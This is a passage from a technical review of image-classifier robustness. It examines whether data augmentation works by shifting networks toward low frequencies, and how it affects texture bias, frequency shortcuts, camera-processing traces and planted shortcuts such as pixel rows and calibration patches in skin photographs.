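Noise training improved accuracy on images corrupted with noise, whose energy is relatively high-frequency, but reduced it on fog and low contrast, whose energy is mostly low-frequency. Average accuracy rose by about six points. Mean corruption error, which divides each error rate by the ordinary model's before averaging, improved only from 100 to 98, partly because the error rate on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. Adversarial training had a mean corruption error of 108, worse than ordinary training,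 while AutoAugment scored 64.

The low-pass filter tests how much of the effect comes from ignoring high frequencies. It matched noise training on average and also did worse than the ordinary model on fog and low contrast, which supports the frequency explanation. But it raised accuracy on shot noise to only 74%, compared with 92% for noise training. Learning to handle noise therefore seems to involve more than discarding fine detail, although a stronger filter might have narrowed the gap.

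High-pass filtering gives further support. On ImageNet, a model with a high-pass filter in front of it was 65% accurate on fog and 49% on low contrast, compared with 57% and 44% for the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10-C, however, high-pass filtering lowered accuracy on every corruption.

Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offers the rival explanation that an augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. Similarity between augmentation and corruption, measured in a feature space for image transformations, correlated strongly with performance. Recent augmentations also did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark. Similarity could account for much of the gain on shot noise, which looks a lot like the Gaussian noise used in training. Similarity alone less clearly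 explains the losses on fog and contrast, so both explanations probably hold in part.

### Fog noise

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise generated to match how strongly the fog corruption changes each frequency.

The model trained on fog noise became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as its heat map showed. But its accuracy on actual fog, a corruption made up of those low frequencies, fell at every level of severity, from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the heaviest.

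Yin and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, which contain most of the information in natural images. Another likely reason is that matching the strength of each frequency does not reproduce the spatial structure of fog.

Labeling a corruption by its frequency can be misleading, as with low contrast. Reducing contrast multiplies every deviation from the average brightness by the same factor, so it weakens coarse and fine detail in equal proportion. Yet the difference between the original and the altered image is mostly low-frequency, because it is a fainter copy of the original, whose energy is also mostly low-frequency. A model that has learned to treat faint patterns as noise may therefore fail on low-contrast images, and a test that only adds waves to the image would not reveal this weakness.

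### Adversarial perturbations

The tiny changes that fool a model are not always high-frequency, despite a common belief that they are, so blurring or compressing an image may not remove them. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model did contain more high frequencies than natural images do. But the model was vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker could still succeed after a filter had removed the high ones. After adversarial training, the most effective perturbations were mostly low-frequency.

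The pattern also depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither high- nor low-frequency in general. It adds that filtering experiments can't determine this, because removing low frequencies also removes much of the information about the label. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), models trained on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to perturbations at both ends of the spectrum, while models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were much more vulnerable at low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

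### AugMix and pairs of specialised models

AutoAugment's results suggested that varied augmentation could avoid the trade-off. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea. AugMix applies three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotation and shearing, to an image, then blends the results with each other and with the original. An added loss term encourages the model to make similar predictions for the original and two such blends. AugMix leaves out noise, blur and any other operation that overlaps with the benchmark's corruptions.

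AugMix lowered a Wide ResNet's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 11.2%. Randomly chosen operations alone lowered it to 17.0%, and blending and the consistency term produced the remaining reduction. In the Fourier heat maps, the ordinary model's error rate exceeded 80% at high frequencies. The AugMix model was much more robust at middle and high frequencies and remained robust at low ones. A model can therefore become less sensitive to high frequencies without training on noise and without the usual loss of robustness at low frequencies.

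The heat map for Cutout resembled that of the ordinary model. Cutout reduced the error rate on unaltered images from 5.2% to 4.4% but left the error rate on corrupted images almost unchanged, at 26.8%. Cutout is therefore a clear counterexample to the general claim that augmentation works by moving models toward low frequencies.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced their heat maps to study reliance on "spurious high-frequency correlations". The maps can't identify such correlations because the added waves have no relation to the label. AugMix may have reduced the model's reliance on spurious detail or helped it use useful detail more reliably.

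Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, combined two specialised networks, both already trained with AugMix. They trained one further on Gaussian noise and blur, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values in its first layer, and the other on contrast changes. They call the first network a high-frequency expert because it withstands high-frequency corruptions, which means it relies less on high-frequency detail.

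Contrast training improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness changes without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Training can therefore make models more robust to low-frequency corruptions, and fog noise probably failed because of the kind of alteration it makes, not just its frequencies.

The combined model also did well, but splitting the frequencies between its networks seems to have contributed little. The table gives results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and each row shows the result of averaging two networks' predictions.

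| Pair of networks | Error, unaltered images | Error, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Both AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both with noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One with noise and blur, one with contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, plus the first-layer penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the additional augmentations. Dividing them between two specialist models lowered the error on corrupted images by only 0.6 points, and the first-layer penalty lowered it by another 2.5 points.

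Saikia and colleagues also tested the larger version of their pair on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and object poses. Its error rate was 1.5 points lower than a standard pair's, a gain they call marginal. ObjectNet is a more relevant test of shortcuts than noise or fog, and the small gain suggests that robustness across the frequency spectrum does little to stop a model from relying on backgrounds.

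### Training on the waves themselves

A heat map is less informative if the model has trained on the kind of waves used to test it. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added single waves of random frequency and direction to the operations in AugMix. They tested the model on CIFAR-10 with waves shifted to positions it had not seen in training. The waves in the table have a norm of 2, half the strength that Yin and colleagues used.

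| Training | Mean error across waves | Error for the worst wave | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 46% | 88% | 27.0% |
| AugMix | 28% | 83% | 10.9% |
| AugMix with waves | 9% | 15% | 9.9% |

Training with AugMix removed more than half of the errors on corrupted images, but a single wave could still make the model fail on 83% of the test set. Adding waves during training made the model robust at all frequencies, but lowered the error on corrupted images by only one more point. The model did not generally get worse at low frequencies, although it lost some accuracy on contrast changes and impulse noise.

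Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective on robustness is. Their results suggest that a heat map is a poor substitute for testing a model on the corruption of interest, especially when an augmentation resembles the waves used to make the map.

Other Fourier-based augmentations are meant to change an image's style but not its content. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *FOUND* (2025) blends the amplitudes of two images and keeps the phases of the first, on the assumption that phase carries structure and amplitude carries style. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes several related methods, including one that exchanges amplitudes between images to help models work in new domains. *D-GAP* (2025) combines changes to frequencies and pixels,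 guided by the model's gradients.

These methods work more by decorrelating image features from labels than by shifting models toward low frequencies. If the images of one class share a typical colour cast or overall texture, swapping amplitudes at random weakens the link between that feature and the label. The methods could leave a shortcut such as a watermark in a particular corner largely in place, because the watermark's position depends on phase.

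### Which frequencies decide the prediction

Hybrid images test reliance more directly than added waves do. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class. A hybrid might have the broad shading of a ship and the fine detail of a dog. The label the model assigns shows which part it relies on more.

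They then moved the boundary between the two parts until the model chose both labels equally often. The lower this boundary, the fewer low frequencies the model needs to choose the first image's label. The boundary was at 0.53 of the highest frequency for an ordinary network trained on grey CIFAR-10 images, and at 0.37 for a network trained to represent images as neurons in the mouse visual cortex do. Networks trained adversarially or with augmentations for corruption robustness also relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did.

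This is better evidence for the shift than heat maps, because each part of a hybrid image carries information about a label. But the low-frequency part includes both the object and its background, so a model that chooses "ship" may be responding to a broad area of blue water.

A bias toward low frequencies is not enough for robustness either. Li and colleagues placed blurring filters of different strengths in front of a network. Moderate blurring improved accuracy on corrupted images, but stronger blurring reduced it. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models were biased toward low frequencies and still did worse on corrupted images than the ordinary model, possibly because their accuracy on unaltered images was already low.

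*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested a method that directly steers a network toward low frequencies. The method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points but lowered it on unaltered images by 0.6. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C by combining generated images with stylisation, up from AutoAugment's 86% in 2019. The largest gains since 2019 have come from more varied training images, and frequency steering on its own has added little.

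*FastDINOv2* (2025) trained a network on low-frequency images first and introduced fine detail later. Unexpectedly, the network became more robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog. The paper attributes this to stronger reliance on high frequencies.

### Where "high frequency" begins

Researchers still use heat maps, but they disagree on which frequencies count as low or high. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) counts a wave on 32-by-32-pixel images as low-frequency if its horizontal and vertical frequencies add up to at most 8. Only 14% of the cells in the heat map meet this definition, and the rest count as high-frequency. When Yin and colleagues measured the high-frequency share of a corruption, their filter kept about 71% of the cells. Both definitions of "high" include frequencies that others would call mid-frequency.

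The choice of frequency bands affects the conclusions. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) divides the spectrum into four bands and finds that much of what earlier work calls high-frequency belongs to the middle bands. It also finds that in vision-language models, the prompt's wording changes which frequencies the model uses, so the preference is not a fixed property of the image encoder. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) calls the bands ill-defined and averages its results over four cutoffs.

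Studies classify even blur differently, so the same frequency label can refer to opposite interventions. Yin and colleagues treat blur as a high-frequency corruption because it removes fine detail. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) calls it low-frequency, presumably because it leaves the low frequencies.

### High-frequency, fragile and spurious cues

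This literature often mixes up high-frequency, fragile and spurious cues. A fragile cue is one that a given corruption easily destroys. High-frequency cues are often fragile under noise or blur, but neither property makes a cue spurious. Some possible cues for "cow" illustrate this. The last column gives the effect the linear model predicts.

| Cue | Frequency | Fragile under noise | Status | Effect of noise training |
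|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shape of the body | low | no | core | mostly kept |
| Fine texture of the coat | high | yes | core | weakened |
| Green area of the pasture | low | no | spurious | mostly kept |
| Blades of grass | high | yes | spurious | weakened |

Noise training removes a shortcut only in the last row, and the same mechanism weakens a core feature. Models can also have a texture bias or rely on a few frequencies specific to one class, but a general shift toward low frequencies does not separate core cues from spurious ones in those cases either.

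*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of misleading low-frequency cues. The researchers took six kinds of images in which fine texture matters, including tissue samples, textiles and satellite photographs, removed one frequency band at a time from the test images, and measured the drop in accuracy. Ordinary networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest bands. The researchers attribute this reliance to background features such as shading and camera effects.

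They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained new networks. Accuracy improved by up to 10% on familiar data and by up to 40% on corrupted data such as foggy images. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, the gain on familiar data was only 0.6%. In two tests on everyday photographs with new types of background, accuracy rose by 8% and 4%.

The gains on familiar data are a little surprising, because an ordinary shortcut would help there. They may mean that strong low-frequency variation, spurious or not, makes useful texture harder to learn. The gains on new backgrounds fit the shortcut explanation better. In either case, Gaussian noise would be a poor augmentation for these images, since the shrinkage formula predicts that it would keep the shading and weaken the texture.

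## Texture, frequency shortcuts and camera traces

Fine texture was the useful cue in the images that Şirin and colleagues studied, but researchers have more often suspected that texture is a shortcut in everyday photographs. This suspicion goes back largely to an experiment with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin.

### Texture bias and stylised training

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used stylisation to make 1,280 pictures, most of which combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another. Ten people and four networks assigned each picture to one of 16 classes. The researchers calculated the shape bias, the number of answers that matched the shape divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and between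 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

To change this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The painting is unrelated to the label, so this applies decorrelation to texture. To check that it worked, they used a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show most shapes. The correct label was among this network's top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10% of stylised images when it was trained and tested on those. Local texture had therefore lost most of its value as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%.

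Training on stylised images alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, partly because texture is often a useful cue and probably also because photographs look different from the training images. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the originals avoided this loss and gave an accuracy of 76.7%. Joint training also lowered the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3.

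The network trained only on stylised images handled most distortions better than the ordinary network, but it handled blur worse. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because paintings contain many high frequencies and the network came to rely on sharp edges. If so, stylised training made the network rely more on shape without making it rely more on low frequencies.

Later measurements support this. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. The model trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81, against 0.21 for the ordinary model. But when a filter left only the low frequencies, it kept 56% of its accuracy, while the ordinary model kept 63%. The low-frequency explanation therefore doesn't account for training on stylised images, which is probably the best-known augmentation that changes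 which cues a network uses.

The same study found that shape bias poorly predicts how well a model performs on new data. Models with a stronger shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Excluding adversarially trained models, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on sketches and other renditions, and not at all with accuracy on corrupted images. Models that could use some high-frequency detail tended to do better on everything except adversarial attacks, although the gains levelled off. According to the study, this advantage could come from shortcuts in the datasets.

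### Doubts about the texture test

Other researchers question whether the original test measured texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the mixed pictures includes colours and small contours. It also covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them toward shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise finds that the pictures separate the two cues imperfectly, and notes that all 1,280 come from just 160 shape images and 48 texture images.

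Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mostly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

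| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias toward texture. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because by their own measurements on a sample of images, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. A stronger texture filter might have reduced accuracy more, but it would also have damaged shape.

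The difference between the two ResNet-50 columns is more informative, because the architecture and the test are the same. The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6-by-6 shuffle. That recipe combined stronger augmentation with more regularisation and longer training, so the experiment doesn't show how much augmentation contributed.

Whether texture is a shortcut also depends on the task. In the same tests, networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, which is a reasonable way to recognise a field or a residential area. Many medical networks relied on colour. Stylised training would remove a core feature from the satellite task, and probably from the medical tasks too, since stylisation also changes colour.

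### How to find a frequency shortcut

"Texture" is a broad category, and a network might recognise one class by its texture and another by its outline. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for the frequencies that a network uses for each class.

They first used artificial images to test the common idea that networks learn low frequencies first. They divided the spectrum into four bands and built four datasets of four classes each. In every dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, while the others contained frequencies from three or all four bands. A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, even when that class was confined to the highest band. The network therefore started with the class that was easiest to tell apart.

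This result contradicts the claim that networks always learn low spatial frequencies first. It doesn't refute the theory people often derive that claim from, because the theory mostly concerns regression and a different kind of frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output changes with its input.

Photographs showed a similar pattern. In ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebra pictures are unusually strong in middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird pictures are unusually weak across almost the whole spectrum. Networks learned to distinguish these two classes early in training.

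To find the frequencies that a trained network relies on for a given class, Wang and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Remove one frequency from the images of that class and record how much the network's loss rises.
2. Do the same for every other frequency, and rank the frequencies by the rise in loss.
3. Keep the top 5%. This set is the class's dominant frequency map.
4. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only these frequencies remain, and classify the results.

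The true-positive rate is the share of the class's filtered images that the network still classifies correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of other classes' filtered images that it assigns to this class. If both are high, the network tends to predict the class from these few frequencies almost regardless of what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues call this a frequency shortcut.

### What augmentation did to frequency shortcuts

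The four networks are all ResNet-18s, one trained without these augmentations and the other three with AutoAugment, AugMix and stylised images respectively. All four had between 86% and 92% accuracy on unfiltered images. The table gives true-positive rates on filtered images, with false-positive rates in brackets.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 0.80 (0.12) | 0.54 (0.19) | 0.80 (0.04) |
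| AutoAugment | 0.26 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.01) |
| AugMix | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.24) | 0.34 (0.03) |
| Stylised images | 0.06 (0.00) | 0.06 (0.06) | 0.98 (0.55) |

AutoAugment weakened all three shortcuts. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Stylised training nearly eliminated both but produced a new shortcut for Siamese cats. The network trained without augmentation recognised 80% of the cats from their top frequencies, but it rarely mistook other classes for cats. After stylised training, the network labelled more than half of the images from other classes as cats when it saw only the cat frequencies. Wang and colleagues describe this shortcut as based on shape, so steering a network away from texture can give it a different shortcut.

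The true-positive rates change in steps of 0.02, which implies 50 test images per class. The zebra rates for AugMix and AutoAugment therefore correspond to 8 and 13 images, a difference that could easily be sampling error. The drop from 40 images without augmentation is much too large for that, but each row appears to come from a single trained network.

The researchers also tested each network on its own top frequencies. Despite its low rate, the AugMix network may therefore still use the frequencies that the ordinary network used for zebras, but along with others, so that no 5% is enough on its own. The results for the top 10% suggest this, with the AugMix network recognising 68% of zebras and the AutoAugment network 64%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. The container-ship results held up better, at 90% for AugMix and 2% for AutoAugment.

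A low rate can also mean that a network performs poorly on filtered images in general. Wang and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a different type of network, on images filtered with the maps from the stylised ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 had recognised 6% of the container ships, but the transformer recognised 92%, so the filtered images still contained enough information to identify a ship.

None of this shows that the frequencies are spurious. Stripes are a good sign of a zebra, so a network that uses them is not necessarily making a mistake. The evidence of harm is a picture of a person in zebra-striped clothes, which the network confidently labelled "zebra". The larger test is less convincing because it marked networks wrong for not labelling a horse "zebra". Wang and colleagues collected artistic images of related classes for this test, using horses in place of zebras. The networks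 labelled the horses "zebra" at most 6% of the time, with or without augmentation.

### Frequency shortcuts in full ImageNet

The ranking method also scores each frequency separately, so it can miss pairs of frequencies that matter a great deal together even if the network can do without either one. It is also slow. The researchers estimated that analysing a ResNet-18 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 354 days.

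Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a search over groups of frequencies. The search divides the spectrum into large patches, keeps a random 60% of them, and measures how well the network recognises each class from what remains. After many trials, it divides the best selections for each class into smaller patches and repeats the process. Six rounds leave about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). The search took about nine days on ImageNet.

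With the new search, the true-positive rate for the ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-10 rose from 0.08 to 0.88 for airliners and from 0.02 to 0.90 for oxen. Some of the rates in the augmentation experiment may therefore be low because the old method missed shortcuts. The 2025 study does not use the new search to repeat the comparison of augmentations, so it remains uncertain how far AutoAugment and AugMix reduce frequency shortcuts.

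Weak frequency shortcuts were common in full ImageNet, but strong ones were rare. A ResNet-50 recognised more than 10% of the filtered images in 421 of the 1,000 classes, more than half in 33 classes, and more than 90% in only one class, "window screen", which is a fine mesh. A ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the filtered window screens but only 66% of the unfiltered ones, so the content that the filter removed seems to have made them harder to recognise.

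Wang and colleagues then compared classes that had such shortcuts with classes that did not:

- On newly collected photographs, corrupted images and images altered by a simple adversarial attack, networks did better on the shortcut classes.
- On cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions, they did worse on the shortcut classes.
- On black-and-white sketches, the two groups were about equal.

Their explanation is that corruptions and attacks leave most of the texture intact, while renditions replace it. A frequency shortcut is therefore harmful only where the frequencies stop indicating the class. Networks were already better at the shortcut classes on ordinary test images, so part of the advantage on corrupted images may simply be that these classes are easier. That can't explain why the order reversed on renditions, so the reversal is the stronger evidence that relying on these frequencies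 can be harmful.

The transformer with the most shortcut classes was also more robust than a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy, scoring 57.7% on corrupted images compared with 48.9%. The networks differ in architecture and training, so shortcuts may not be the reason for the difference in robustness. But the result shows that a network can have many frequency shortcuts and still learn other useful features.

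### Augmenting with the maps

The maps can also serve as an augmentation. In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed a map for each class. They then trained a new network, filtering a random share of the images in each pass with the map of a different class while keeping the original labels. A picture of a truck might retain only the frequencies that had been enough to recognise a ship. Those frequencies become a less reliable sign of a ship, so the network has to learn something else about ships. DFM-X is therefore a form of decorrelation and fairly close to a targeted augmentation, although it removes most of the information in each picture it alters.

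The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-18 with half of the images filtered.

| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 77.5% |
| DFM-X | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% |
| AugMix and DFM-X | 92.0% | 84.6% |
| AutoAugment | 93.5% | 82.8% |
| AutoAugment and DFM-X | 92.7% | 84.4% |

Used alone, DFM-X improved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but AugMix and AutoAugment each improved robustness more. Combining the methods raised accuracy by one or two points on corrupted images and lowered it by about one point on unaltered ones. DFM-X also helped a little against adversarial attacks. Under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, accuracy rose from 10% to 14%, which is still very low.

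These results don't show that DFM-X removes frequency shortcuts, because Wang and colleagues measured robustness and did not compute new maps for the networks they had trained. They also didn't compare the maps with random filters of the same size. If random filters worked equally well, the benefit would come from making the network robust to missing frequencies in general, not from the information about shortcuts.

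### Camera and processing traces

Some shortcuts are almost invisible to people, such as the patterns that JPEG compression, resizing, sharpening and a camera's lens and sensor leave in an image's pixels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that these traces influence vision encoders, networks such as CLIP that turn an image into a representation for other systems to use. An encoder can produce more similar representations for two images because they were processed in the same way.

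Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute the effect to a spurious correlation. Photographers use long lenses for football and different exposure times for birds and kitchens, so the camera settings carry some information about the subject. In ImageNet, class is weakly associated with JPEG settings.

To test the explanation, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 on them. As the share increased, the network became more sensitive to JPEG traces and less accurate on ordinary test images. Its accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial link between class and compression, as one would expect of a shortcut. The network's representation also contained more information about resizing, camera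 maker and aperture, even though the researchers had manipulated only the compression.

When the share was zero, every image had a random JPEG setting, which amounts to a targeted augmentation with one altered copy per image. A simple classifier could then predict the JPEG setting from the network's representation only slightly better than by guessing, and less well than when the network was trained on the original images. Breaking the correlation thus removed most of the JPEG trace from the representation.

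The researchers also tested generic augmentation on the original ImageNet images. Their standard recipe already included RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations to each image. Removing operations from it usually made the network more sensitive to the traces. Adding blur reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Adding colour changes, blur and conversion to grey together worked best, reducing sensitivity to both.

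They measured how accurately a simple classifier can predict a trace from the representation, and how much the trace interferes with recognition, which they call distraction. To measure distraction for JPEG compression, they classified each test image by its most similar training images under two conditions. In the first, training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting and all others had a different one. In the second, this was reversed. Distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, so it is zero for a network that ignores compression. They measured distraction for camera traces in a similar way, by comparing image searches.

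The last column of the table adds a layer on top of the finished network, trained to make the JPEG setting hard to predict.

| Measurement | Standard recipe | With colour, blur and grey | With the added layer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting JPEG setting (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| Predicting resizing (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| Predicting camera maker (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 18.9% |
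| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 78.2% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

Augmentation roughly halved the distraction caused by camera traces and lowered accuracy by about one point. A simple classifier could still predict the traces from the model's representation well above chance. Someone who inspected only the representation would have underestimated the benefit, because a network can encode a cue without relying on it much.

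The augmentations also raised accuracy on corrupted images from 44.2% to 45.0%, on renditions from 34.5% to 37.7% and on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker reliance on the traces. But training on grey images could also help directly with black-and-white sketches. The added layer is a cleaner test of their explanation, because its training involved JPEG compression but no colour changes or blur. Attaching the layer to existing encoders improved accuracy on these three test sets in many cases, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive to the traces. Accuracy sometimes fell for less sensitive encoders such as DINOv2, whose original training already included colour changes, blur and conversion to grey.

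## Experiments with one known shortcut

The cleanest test of an augmentation uses a shortcut that researchers introduce themselves, because they know the cue and can control how closely it follows the label. Stojnić and colleagues did this by assigning JPEG settings to classes. After training a model on such data, researchers can test it on images that lack the cue or pair it with the wrong class. The change in accuracy directly measures how much the model relies on the cue. Weights and heat maps don't provide such a direct measure.

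Even then, accuracy may improve because the augmentation broke the link between cue and label, or because it made the training data more varied, which also helps on datasets without any known shortcut. Researchers can separate these two causes by altering only the cue, or by breaking the correlation without adding new images.

### A planted row of pixels

In their experiment with planted rows, Shen and colleagues included an augmentation that altered only the cue. They took the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and added a row of random values to one colour channel. The row had one fixed height in the upper half of cat pictures and another in the lower half of dog pictures. They varied the share of pictures that contained a row, trained a ResNet-20 in three ways, and tested it on pictures without the row:

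- Without augmentation, the network saw the central 28 by 28 pixels of each picture.
- With random crops, it saw a random 28-by-28 piece in each pass through the data, so the animal and the row moved together.
- With a moving row, the row shifted up or down by up to two pixels in each pass, while the animal stayed in place.

The experiment used three pairs of heights. The table shows the row's possible positions in the cropped picture, counting from 0 at the top, and how often position alone would identify the animal in pictures that contained the row.

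| Original height (cat, dog) | Cat rows after shifting | Dog rows after shifting | Accuracy from position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 22 | 5 to 9 | 18 to 22 | 100% |
| 12, 19 | 8 to 12 | 15 to 19 | 100% |
| 15, 16 | 11 to 15 | 12 to 16 | 60% |

For heights 15 and 16, test accuracy stayed about the same with either augmentation, for almost any share of pictures containing the row. Decorrelation explains this well, since the shifted positions overlap almost completely. For the other two pairs, the row's position still always identified the class, yet moving only the row raised test accuracy, and random crops sometimes raised it further.

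Moving the row left the animals unchanged, so more varied pictures of cats and dogs can't explain that gain. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shift made the cue harder to learn. This may be because the network now has to learn five positions per class, each occurring a fifth as often. But a moving row may also act as mild noise that discourages memorisation. A control with the same movement but a row unrelated to the class would help to rule this out.

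The paper's theorems also don't cover this result. Their theoretical network treats every patch alike, so it can't distinguish the top of a picture from the bottom. If the same row is equally common in both classes, its effects on the gradient cancel, so the network would never learn it as a cue, with or without augmentation. A ResNet can detect position, probably in part from how it pads the edges of an image. The experiment supports the general idea that augmentation can slow the learning of a cue, but it doesn't test the theorems.

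The additional benefit of random crops is harder to attribute, because crops help even when nobody has planted a cue. In the CIFAR-10 test described earlier, Shen and colleagues found that a fixed augmented copy helped nearly as much as a new image when at least half the images were independent.

They argue that one copy per image is too few to teach the network a symmetry, and that the benefit comes from showing features, such as a cat's ear, in slightly different places. This is plausible, although thousands of single copies might together teach some tolerance to shifts. Either way, part of the advantage of crops over the moving row probably comes from more varied data.

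More data doesn't always help, however. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used strips of 15 pixels as inputs, with one pixel showing the class and the rest containing noise. In the original dataset, the informative pixel appeared about equally often at every position. Adding correctly labelled examples that always had it at the same position left test accuracy unchanged or lowered it, unless the noise was very strong.

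### Coloured patches in skin photographs

A similar cue occurs in real photographs of skin lesions, some of which include a coloured patch for calibrating the camera. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied a collection in which 46% of the 19,298 benign images had such patches, but none of the 2,506 malignant ones did.

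They trained a standard classifier and tested its reliance on the patches in two ways. They pasted patches into malignant test images, excluding any where the patch covered the lesion. They also removed patches from benign test images by inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill an area with artificial skin. To correct the classifier, they removed the patches from the benign training images in the same way and retrained it. The table shows the share of images each classifier labelled correctly.

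| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with patch, unaltered | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign with patch, patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |

The ordinary test set would have shown little of this. Across all test images, retraining lowered the share of malignant images labelled correctly from 90.2% to 86.8% and raised the share of benign ones from 75.0% to 77.5%. Painting out the patches added no images and little variety, so the large improvements in the table almost certainly come from breaking the correlation between patches and labels.

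The retrained classifier still missed about half of the malignant lesions when a patch was present. Painting artificial skin over the same area did not have a similar effect, so the patch's location wasn't the problem. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the classifier missed these lesions because the patches were unfamiliar, since it had seen none in training.

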